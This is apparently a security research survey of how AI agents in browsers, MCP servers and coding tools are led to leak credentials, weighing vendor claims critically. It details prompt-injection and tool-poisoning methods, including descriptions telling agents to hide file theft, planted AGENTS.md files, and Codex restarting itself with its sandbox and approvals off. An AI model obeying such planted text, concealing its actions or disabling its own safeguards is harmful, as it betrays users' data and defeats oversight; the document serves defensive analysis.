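Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built a version that asks the user before data crosses from one origin to another. But a single site can hold both private and public material. *SPIDES* (2026) gives the example of a social network message containing instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both are on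 the same origin, so the policy allows the copy. The same problem can occur on GitHub, where a private repository and a public comment can share an origin.

### BioShocking

In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai now owns, published an attack that carried a credential from one site to another in this way. LayerX named it BioShocking, after a video game in which a character is conditioned to obey a certain phrase. Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking* credits LayerX researcher Roy Paz with the work.

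The attack starts when a user opens the attacker's page, which contains a puzzle game, and asks the agent to solve it. The first question is a simple sum. The game rejects the agent's correct answer because it accepts wrong ones, such as five for two plus two. Once the agent works this out, the game sends it to another page to copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects the browser to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer. The user is logged in, so GitHub shows the repository, and the agent copies the SSH login details it finds there. It then submits them as its final answer, which sends them to the attacker.

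The credentials were a username and password, not an SSH key file. LayerX used a harmless text file in a controlled test, so no real user lost anything. It says all six products it tried completed the theft, and its screenshots show the agent celebrating a win. According to LayerX, none of the six recognised the theft as something their safety rules forbade.

The same-origin policy would have stopped the puzzle's own script from reading the GitHub page, but redirects are normal for a website, and the agent carried the data back itself. GitHub received a request from a logged-in employee's browser for a page the employee was allowed to see. An attacker would still have had to know where the credentials were stored and find a victim with access who would ask an agent to play the game. LayerX controlled both the game and the repository, so its test doesn't show how often that would happen.

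According to LayerX, an agent that believes it is in a game applies the game's rules instead of its usual safety rules. That is plausible, but the published test doesn't establish it. LayerX doesn't report testing whether the agents would copy the same file without the rigged sums, and doesn't give the number of attempts or the model versions. The user's request may have mattered as much as the game. In many prompt injections the planted text conflicts with the user's request, but here the user had asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. Copying from a text box would be an ordinary step in a puzzle, but this box was in an employer's private repository, a warning sign that a person playing the game would probably have noticed.

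LayerX had told the companies months before it published. It gives their responses as follows:

| Product | Company | Date reported | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
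| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or how Anthropic's patch failed. In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) reported the same outcomes based on LayerX's account and was still seeking comment from the companies.

Some of these results are now out of date because OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, the only product in which LayerX's test confirmed a fix. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, neither of which LayerX's test covered.

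Later in August, Anthropic made its extension, previously a beta for paying customers, generally available and added a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request before the action runs. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks written by professional testers succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best protections available in November 2025. With the new protections, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say whether the attacks included anything like LayerX's puzzle. Comparing actions with the request may also be harder when the request is to win a game whose rules the attacker wrote.

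### A click that nobody made

In July 2026 Manifold Security, another security firm, reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome that attackers could exploit without persuading the model. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw.

Anthropic's website, claude.ai, can show a button that opens the Claude for Chrome side panel with a ready-made task. The button carries an identifier that tells the extension which task to start. Another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai can add such a button and click it with a script. The browser marks whether each click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code typed into the browser's developer console. Claude for Chrome accepted the click, although the log showed that it came from a script.

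The attacker could choose from nine tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document with its comments, and calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold rated it 9.6.

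In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to the nine tasks to fix a flaw that LayerX had described in April and named ClaudeBleed. The extension had trusted any script running on claude.ai. A script that another extension inserts into a page runs under that page's origin, so checking the origin could not distinguish it from Anthropic's own code, and the script could give Claude any instruction. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that the fix restricted the requests without restricting who could make them.

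Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying that the earlier ClaudeBleed report covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, it marked the earlier report as resolved. The Hacker News found that the flaw was still present in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and that there was no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't mention the flaw.

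The danger comes mainly from extensions with limited permissions. An extension that can only change pages on claude.ai cannot read Gmail, but it could start a task in Claude for Chrome, which can. This makes Claude for Chrome a confused deputy. An extension that can already read every site the user visits would not need Claude's help. Manifold demonstrated that an extension could start a task, but did not demonstrate the theft of a credential. The attacker cannot write Claude's instructions, and The Hacker News reports no victims and describes no way for the contents of the inbox to reach the attacker.

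Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which uses the term loosely, since the attacker supplies no text for the model to obey. Claude receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote, through the channel that normally carries the user's requests. The attack worked the same way with three Claude models, and training a model to distrust web pages would not have prevented it. Manifold proposes adding one line to the extension to reject clicks made by scripts.

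In BioShocking, the page redirected a real request from the user, while in the forged-click attack the user had asked for nothing. The login was valid in both cases, so the agent had to infer what the user wanted from signals in the browser, which strangers' pages and other extensions can imitate. Anthropic's guidance makes users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including when it guesses wrong.

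Other companies' products have had related weaknesses. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that Forever Security had used a single extension to reach the assistants in five products, including Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and the extension inserted code into that page. It could then direct the agent in every product except Chrome, and could read files on the user's computer in Chrome and Comet. These were also demonstrations, and the attacker's extension had to be running in the browser already. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account.

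## Malicious MCP servers in the WhatsApp demonstration and the postmark-mcp package

The forged clicks in Claude for Chrome came from a second extension that the user had installed. Users can give attackers access in a similar way by installing a malicious MCP server. The server can steer the model through its tool descriptions or steal the data that passes through it.

Two cases from 2025 show these methods separately. In April, Invariant Labs, an agent security company, demonstrated a server whose tool description led an agent to leak a user's WhatsApp messages. In September, someone published an email server called postmark-mcp that sent messages normally but also copied them to an outside address, without manipulating the agent.

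### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and reported two tests with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For one test, the researchers wrote an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers but also accepted a text note, which addition does not require. In the tool's description, they told the model that the tool would fail unless the model first read two files and copied their contents into the note. The files held the user's private SSH key and Cursor's settings for its MCP servers, which often include the servers' credentials. They also told the model to talk about arithmetic and not to mention the files.

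When the researchers used the tool in Cursor, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of the call and hid the SSH key even in the expanded view, so a user would have thought they were approving an addition.

A malicious server on the user's own computer normally runs under the user's account, so it can open the SSH key directly, without tool poisoning, unless someone has restricted its access. Tool poisoning matters more when the server runs elsewhere, because the agent can open files that the server cannot reach. It also lets the attacker use things that only the agent has, including the conversation and the tools of other servers.

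In Invariant Labs' other test, researchers connected Cursor to a legitimate server that could send email and a malicious one that offered only an addition tool. The addition tool's description included a false technical notice that the email tool had to send all messages to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the researchers asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address and did not mention the change in its reply. The attack did not require the agent to call the addition tool. The host had put both servers' tool descriptions in the same list, and nothing stopped one server's description from changing how the model used the other server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

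An attacker can also write a poisoned description that takes effect only after a particular trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one with an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be any text in the format of an API key, so that the agent sends the conversation only when it appears to contain one.

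### The random fact and the WhatsApp history

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a description that changed after the user had approved the tool. The researchers connected an agent to whatsapp-mcp, a legitimate server that gives the agent access to a personal WhatsApp account. According to Willison, whatsapp-mcp has tools for searching contacts and for reading and sending messages. The researchers also connected the agent to a malicious server whose only tool returned a random fact of the day.

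The first time the malicious server ran, it gave the fact tool a harmless description, and the user approved it. The second time, it gave a different description under the same name. Some applications showed users a tool's description at installation but did not notify them of later changes, so the original approval still applied. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to a known problem with public software registries, where a publisher can release a harmless package and add harmful code in an update.

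The fact tool still worked as before, but its new description contained an instruction that WhatsApp messages now had to go through a certain phone number, with the intended recipient named in the text and a list of recent chats attached as proof of identity. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, it called whatsapp-mcp with the attacker's number and the stolen chats. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the chats, because the attacker was the recipient.

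The malicious server never handled the stolen messages. It had no access to the WhatsApp account and did not contact the honest server, so sandboxing it would not have prevented the theft. The agent was the confused deputy. It had the user's permission to read and send messages, and it used that permission on behalf of an attacker who had supplied only a tool description.

The user still had to approve the outgoing message. The approval dialog showed the attacker's phone number, which a person who relies on a contact list might not recognise as wrong. The message looked like a short greeting because a long run of spaces had pushed the rest past the right edge of the box, and Cursor did not show a scrollbar. Cursor roughly followed the protocol's advice to show a tool's inputs, but only a user who scrolled sideways would have seen the stolen data.

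Invariant Labs says the attack can take a user's entire chat history "when in context". The tool description asked for the results of an earlier request to list chats. The agent forwarded what it had already loaded, so the amount depended on what the user had asked for earlier in the session. Invariant Labs shows that the attack worked but gives no success rate and reports no victims. A chat history is not itself a credential, though it may contain passwords and login codes that people have sent each other. The clearest theft of credentials in this research is the earlier test with the SSH key.

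### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark kept an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone else published a copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark later said it had no involvement with the package.

The copied server worked. When an agent called its `sendEmail` tool with a recipient, a subject and a message, the server read the company's Postmark token from an environment variable and used it to send the email through Postmark. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line that put a fixed outside address in the blind-copy field. Postmark then sent a copy of each email to that address, and the intended recipient could not see this.

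The agent did not choose the extra recipient. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which the tool has no blind-copy input. The server added the address after the model called the tool, then returned a success message that included the intended recipient and the subject but omitted the blind copy. The model would have made the same call even if it had ignored every injected instruction, and a user who read every input in the confirmation dialog would still have approved it.

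A scanner that looks for poisoned tool descriptions would also have found nothing suspicious. Snyk, which sells security tools and recommends its own MCP scanner in the same article, acknowledges that this attack used a backdoor in the code and did not depend on prompts. The request reached Postmark with the customer's valid token and looked like an ordinary email with a blind copy.

The security company Koi discovered the added line. Koi sells a service that checks software packages before companies install them. Koi says it contacted the publisher, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. The package was gone by 25 September. Deleting it stopped new installations, but copies already installed could keep sending emails to the outside address.

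Emails can carry credentials. A password-reset email contains a link that lets anyone who opens it choose a new password, so someone who receives a blind copy could use the link before the account's owner does. If the service sends its reset emails through the compromised tool, they could also request a reset for another person's account and wait for the copy. Other emails contain login codes, invitations to private systems or API keys that colleagues send each other. A login code may expire within minutes, but an API key usually works until someone cancels it. Postmark therefore advised anyone who had used the package to check their email logs and consider replacing credentials they had sent by email.

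The published code shows that the package copied only some of the emails sent through it, although Koi says it copied every email. Version 1.0.18 did not add a blind copy to emails sent with the server's separate template tool. Companies often use templates for standard messages such as password resets, so some of the most sensitive emails may not have been copied. The backdoor also could not affect emails that a company's software sent to Postmark without using this server. The server also had access to the company's Postmark token, but the published version sent it only to Postmark.

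### How many emails the attacker could have received

The Hacker News reports that postmark-mcp had 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi says that people downloaded it 1,500 times "every single week". The package was available for about ten days, so both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads fell within one week, and they do not show a steady flow of new users.

Koi estimated the damage from the weekly download figure. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the server, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, but its article also states as fact that there were "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails".

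The weakest assumption is the share of downloads in active use. Downloads overstate the number of organisations, because one developer can download several versions and automated systems also fetch packages. The publisher released as many as nineteen versions in three days. If 50 automated systems had fetched each version, they would account for 950 of the 1,643 downloads. Some people may also have downloaded a clean version and never updated it. If 2% of Koi's 1,500 downloads represented active organisations, the same calculation would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day. There is no better evidence for 2% than for 20%, and neither Koi nor Postmark has published a count of copied emails or named a victim.

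The dates also suggest that the attacker had little time to gain users' trust. Postmark says that the publisher "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the backdoor, and Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. But according to Snyk, the first version appeared only two days before version 1.0.16, so people probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name than for its own record. Koi's general warning still holds, because a publisher could wait much longer before adding such a line.

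### Packages that collect data during installation

The postmark-mcp backdoor stole nothing until an agent sent an email, but the npm package mcp-server-pg did not need an agent to start it. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026), a July 2026 entry in a public database of flawed and malicious software, describes a script that npm ran automatically when someone installed the package.

The script collected the computer's name, the user's account name, the names and email addresses of people who had worked on the current project, and the user's GitHub login. It also collected the names of the user's Amazon cloud profiles, details of their Google Cloud account and project, and the comments in their public SSH keys. Developers often put their email address in those comments. The script sent everything to a fixed address. It contained a note describing the collection as anonymous diagnostics and stating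 that it sent no credentials.

The part about credentials appears to be accurate, since the listed data includes no passwords, access tokens or private SSH keys, and a public SSH key is not a secret. The claim of anonymity was false because the script took names, email addresses and account identifiers. An attacker could use these to identify the developer, the cloud services they used and the people they worked with, and then write a convincing message to steal a credential. OSV lists 21 affected versions but does not give the number of people who installed them.

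The same entry includes a broader warning from GitHub's malware database that users should treat any computer with the package as fully compromised and replace every secret on it. That is a sensible precaution after running code from an untrustworthy publisher, but it does not mean the publisher took all those secrets.

A month earlier, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package called mcp-server-postgres. Its publisher had used a name close to that of an official server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. When installed, the package ran a script and sent out the computer's name. As with postmark-mcp, the publisher relied on people recognising the name. A person usually chooses which MCP server to add, though a hijacked agent can also register one itself.

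A model trained to distrust tool descriptions might have resisted the WhatsApp attack, but that training could not have removed the blind copy from postmark-mcp. Nor could it have protected the data that mcp-server-pg sent, which left before any model received a tool description. For both packages, the important decision was whether to run the publisher's code at all.

### Honest servers that pass on an attacker's text

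Checking the publisher does not help if a genuine server returns text that a stranger wrote. Invariant Labs tested this two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack. The researchers removed the malicious server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent requested recent chats, whatsapp-mcp returned that message, and the agent then sent the phone numbers of the user's contacts to the attacker.

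This version was harder to carry out. The instructions that had worked in the tool description failed in a message, so the researchers had to make the message look as if the surrounding data had ended before the instructions began. Invariant Labs hypothesizes that the instructions failed because developers train models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the text the model receives. If so, an attacker who writes a malicious server has an advantage over one who can only send the user a message. Invariant Labs did not measure the difference.

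In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published a similar attack on coding agents and named it agentjacking. The attack used the MCP server of Sentry, an error-reporting service. A website that uses Sentry includes an identifier called a DSN in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the DSN and submit reports with it, but the DSN does not let them read other reports.

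*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack by researchers at Tenet. They submitted a fake error report to Sentry, formatted so that part of it looked like Sentry's own advice. Later, a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent fetched the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and ran a command that the report presented as the solution. The command downloaded a package from npm and ran it under the developer's account.

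Sentry's server correctly returned a report that was in the database. Sentry had accepted the report through a channel that is open to the public by design. The agent had a reason to follow the report's advice, because the developer had asked it to fix the errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* quotes Tenet as saying, "Every action in the chain is authorized". That is true in the same sense as for Hardy's compiler, which had permission to write to the billing file. But the developer had not authorised a stranger to choose which program to run.

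Tenet used its own package to confirm that the attack worked. A malicious package could have taken much more. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists Amazon cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Sentry tokens in environment variables, along with git credentials and the addresses of private repositories. Once a malicious package is running, it can send these out itself, so the model does not have to read or copy a secret.

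Tenet reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but Muncaster's article does not give the number of attempts or the rate for each agent. Tenet also says it saw more than 100 agents act on the fake errors. Hackread reports that these agents were at more than 100 organisations, including one of the largest technology companies in the United States. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that the whole sequence worked where people were using these tools.

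A third figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, counts those for which Tenet found a DSN that would accept a fake report. To reach a developer's credentials, an attacker would also need someone there to connect an agent to Sentry, let it run commands and ask it to deal with the fake error. The number of organisations where all this happens could be much smaller.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. One likely reason is that they could not recognize the fake advice as untrusted, since it came from a service the developer had chosen and matched that service's own format.

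Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry added a filter for the specific text Tenet had used but declined to make a deeper change, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry is right that it cannot stop strangers from submitting text without breaking the way websites report errors. But a filter for one known text is weak, because an attacker can reword the report. Sentry's MCP server could also mark the parts of a report that came from outside and remove their formatting. This would make Sentry's advice harder to imitate, though a model might still follow instructions in plain text.

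### What the July 2026 revision changed

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of MCP released a new version of the standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP applications, so changes to the standard can affect many products. Most of the major changes concern how clients and servers communicate. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists the authorisation changes as minor.

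The most important of these protects the OAuth login. After the user approves access, an authorisation server gives the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. An agent may connect to many MCP servers that use different authorisation servers, and an attacker might control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker causes the client to misidentify the authorisation server that issued a code. The client sends a legitimate server's code to the attacker, who may be able to use it to obtain access.

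Under the new rules, before the client sends the user to log in, it must record which authorisation server it expects a response from. If the response includes the issuer's name, the client must compare that name with its record and stop if they differ. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorisation servers include the name. If a server omits it and has not advertised support for this feature, the client continues with the login. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

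The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes five other changes to authorisation. Clients must keep the registration credentials from each authorisation server separate. They must also declare whether they are web or desktop applications, because some authorisation servers had wrongly rejected desktop applications. The remaining changes clarify how clients renew tokens, request additional permissions and find a server's login details. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published for the Agentic AI Foundation, that all of this was already familiar from other uses of OAuth.

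The new version keeps earlier rules about where a token can work. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens issued for a different server, and forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service. If everyone follows these rules, a malicious server cannot use the token it receives to enter the user's account elsewhere.

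None of these rules would have affected postmark-mcp. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules do not cover local servers such as postmark-mcp. The changelog also lists no requirement that applications ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. In the Sentry attack, the developer was entitled to read the error reports, so a stricter login would still have let the agent fetch the fake one.

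Developers also have to decide what an agent may do after it has logged in. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that a token identifies the application that contains the agents, so 200 agents could share one identity. The token's permissions may allow an agent to send email, but they do not determine whether it should send a particular message to a particular person. MCP also does not require a record of such decisions. Tigera sells a product that provides these controls, but its account of what the standard omits is accurate.

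The revision also removes sessions from the protocol, which gives developers a new task. Previously, a server could connect several calls using a session identifier, which the client and server exchanged without involving the model. Now a server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model a short string called a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

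Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that prompt injection could expose these handles, since they are part of the text the model reads and writes. An attacker could then try to use one to reach another person's data. The article's title overstates the danger, because a handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it without checking who sent it. When a remote server uses MCP's authorisation rules, every request must carry a token, and the server can check that the handle belongs to the same user, but the developer has to write that check.

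Such a handle resembles Hardy's capability, but it is ordinary text, so an agent that follows someone else's instructions can copy it into an email or a web request. Servers that require no login are the most exposed because they have no logged-in user to check the handle against. Kale cites a scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet, which found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. The count does not show how many required a login.

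## An instruction file planted in a Downloads folder

In the MCP cases so far, a person had chosen which servers to connect. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a text file containing instructions for OpenAI's Codex to add an MCP server by itself. The security firm found the file, named AGENTS.md, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The firm sells monitoring for AI agents, and its own product had stopped the attack.

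### Directions that load by themselves

A coding agent starts each session without knowing how a project works. To avoid repeating themselves, developers write down which command runs the tests, which tools to use and how to format the code in an instruction file, which the agent reads as standing directions. Codex, Cursor and several other agents share the AGENTS.md format. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md.

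The agents look for these files in slightly different places. Codex reads them before it does any work. If it can't find the top folder of a project, it checks the folder where the user started it, according to the OpenAI documentation that David (2026) cites in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. A file can therefore take effect in a folder that holds no project. Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, but Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. Claude Code also checks every folder above the current one, so an AGENTS.md in Downloads could affect a session in a project that the user unpacked into a subfolder.

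Agents give an instruction file more weight than a tool result such as a web page or an email, and treat it as though the user had written it. That is sensible when the user or a colleague did write it, but the agent can judge this only from the file's name and location. Prompt Security, another vendor, writes that a developer sees such a file as documentation, while the agent sees it as policy. It also points out that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and gives no guidance for files from untrusted sources.

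Attackers can steer agents with ordinary documentation too. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files, which explain how to set up a project, led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. An agent usually has a reason to open a README only when asked to set up the project, whereas it loads an instruction file no matter what the user asks it to do.

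Backslash Security showed this by putting an AGENTS.md in a code repository and running Codex in its unattended mode. The researchers asked Codex only for a greeting, but it first copied the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials. The copy stayed on the same computer, so this was not yet exfiltration. In an attack that daily.dev summarises, a compromised software library wrote the AGENTS.md once it detected that Codex was running. The file's instructions made Codex slow down the user's program and leave the change out of its summaries. In both cases the file came with code that the developer had chosen to use, whereas the file on the customer's computer was not part of a project.

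### The file on the customer's computer

The case began with an alert that Forever Security's software had blocked an agent, partway through a session, from installing an npm package called function-color. The package belonged to a malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to install it to the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder.

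The 13-kilobyte file looked like a set of engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented the installation as setting up tools before starting the user's task. The software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, so the customer lost no credentials to it.

David notes that the file started the installation through a program that exists only on macOS, although the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers. It is therefore unclear what the package would have done on a Mac. The same instructions could have named any other package, so the mismatch is better evidence of carelessness by this attacker than of a flaw in the method.

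Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers attribute it to a website, and they built a page to show this can happen. When a visitor clicks away from the page, the browser downloads a file whose name and contents the page chooses. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page, and David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a notification, while Brave asked the user first. The demonstration makes a website a plausible source but doesn't rule out an email attachment, an unpacked archive or another program on the computer.

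Operating systems have protections against files from the internet. *Downloads and the Mark-of-the-Web* explains that programs on Windows can mark a downloaded file so that other programs handle it more carefully, and macOS has a similar label. These protections mostly apply to programs, which the system won't run until the user approves them. A text file doesn't need approval because opening it in an editor is harmless.

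The attack also requires someone to start an agent in Downloads. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions in that folder on customers' machines. If each customer is a company, one employee may be enough to put it in that half. The figures suggest the habit is common, but they don't show how often the folder contains a planted file.

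### Codex and the attacker's own file

The researchers ran the attacker's file, unchanged, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the real one. They opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it a task.

Codex first followed the file's instruction to register an MCP server named "project-tools" in its main settings. An agent starts a local MCP server by running a command written in its settings, and here that command installed function-color. Unlike tool poisoning, this attack didn't need a misleading description or a working tool, because starting the server was enough to install function-color.

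Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, which blocked the network access that the installation needed. Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. David says the file contained instructions to do this. Cornelißen quotes the researchers as calling the switch "a flag the model wrote itself". Both accounts may be true if the instructions called for a second session and the model composed the command. Either way, the protection is weak against an agent following an attacker's directions, because the agent can turn it off by starting another copy of itself.

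Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The figure is therefore good evidence that Codex would follow the file's directions, but only slight evidence about what the malware does afterwards. Cornelißen notes that the rates come from the firm alone and doesn't give the agents' versions or the number of trials, so the Codex figure could mean 10 successes in 11 attempts or 190 in 200.

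The file's dullness seems to have helped the attack. According to Markovic, Codex refuses a short request to install a package but follows the same request in a long, mundane document. A person reading the file would also find the harmful part hard to spot, because it is one section near the end of several pages of reasonable advice.

### A different file for Claude Code

The researchers then wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test whether Claude Code had the same weakness. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) stresses that nobody found this version on a customer's computer.

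Claude Code sends each request to Anthropic's servers with an OAuth token that identifies the user's account. The planted file contained an instruction to change the address for these requests to one it described as the company's internal gateway. Many companies route such traffic through their own server, so the instruction was not strange in itself. But the address belonged to the researchers, and once the change took effect, Claude Code sent them the user's token with every request. They tried the token on Anthropic's real service, which treated them as the user.

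Here the model changed one line of settings, and the program around it then sent the token as part of its normal work. The model never read or copied the token, so a filter that searched its output for anything resembling a credential would have found only a web address.

Claude Code changed the address in about half of the tests. In about a fifth, it also ran the researchers' code within the same session. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Codex, because the two files asked for different things. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool and say that the attack that worked looks nothing like the Codex one. The 50% rate is for the attack they settled on, and the attacker's original approach would probably have succeeded less often.

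Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this. Cornelißen credits that approval prompt with stopping the other half, while Markovic mentions both the prompt and the model's own refusals. A user who has turned off the prompts would be protected only by the model's refusals.

### What stays after the session

When the game in the BioShocking attack ends, the attacker has a password but no longer controls the browser's agent. To steal something else, they would have to get the user to open another malicious page. But an agent needs to obey an instruction file only once if the file changes the agent's settings.

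The settings that Codex changed apply to the whole computer. If the user tidies Downloads on Monday and opens Codex in an employer's repository on Tuesday, Codex reads its settings, finds the "project-tools" server and runs the attacker's command. Codex treats the entry as the user's own choice, and the model may never read the planted file on Tuesday because it is in another folder.

Malware that runs under the user's account can already take the SSH keys in the home folder. The lasting entry also gives the attacker access to credentials that the user creates later. It can undo a cleanup too, because a deleted package may come back the next time Codex starts. If the command doesn't specify a version, the attacker can change what it runs by publishing a new release. By 26 October the npm registry held only a harmless placeholder under the name function-color, so a leftover entry would now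 install that.

The change to Claude Code is narrower, since it applies only to the folder whose settings the agent edited. But in the next session there, the researchers' server can replace Anthropic's model and send tool calls, including commands to run with the sandbox off. Claude's training offers no protection then, because Claude is no longer choosing the actions. The stolen token also works from any computer for as long as Anthropic's service accepts it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* warns that deleting the planted file undoes none of this. The user has to remove the changed settings by hand and replace the token.

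Ordinary malware has long used the same approach, and in an incident a week after the report it did so without persuading an agent. On 29 October, someone put an altered copy of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that the extension sent out details such as the user's email address and the names of environment variables, though not their values. It also tried to add the attacker's SSH key to the computer, so that the attacker could log in with their own credential instead of a stolen one. On most machines that login would have failed, because turning on remote access requires an administrator's permission. But installing the next, clean version of the extension did not remove what the altered one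 had left behind.

### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended. It compares this to a browser that displays a phishing page. Neither company had replied publicly by 2 November. Both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

The comparison with phishing supports the argument less than it seems to, because browser makers do warn users about known phishing pages. Agent makers have similar options. An agent could check whether an instruction file carries the mark that the operating system puts on downloaded files, or ask before following one in a folder that contains no project. It could also refuse to edit its own settings without a person's approval, as Claude Code normally does. After Meged's attack, OpenAI itself protected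 the instruction file in its issue-sorting workflow.

According to daily.dev, OpenAI had considered a related attack, in which a compromised library writes the AGENTS.md, and concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library. That is reasonable when the attacker's code is already running on the developer's machine and could do the damage directly. It doesn't apply to a file planted in the Downloads folder, because the attacker may have nothing else on the computer until the agent reads it.

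## Passwords leaked by a coding assistant with no attacker

An agent can also expose credentials when nobody has planted instructions for it. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant later admitted to leaking HR tokens and production passwords, which give access to a company's live systems. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

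TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout, so the account probably came from NordLayer. A month earlier, Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) described AI Scout as bringing a company's AI tools, prompts and agents into one view. Because NordLayer sells this software, it may be well placed to see what an agent did, but it also benefits from stories like this one.

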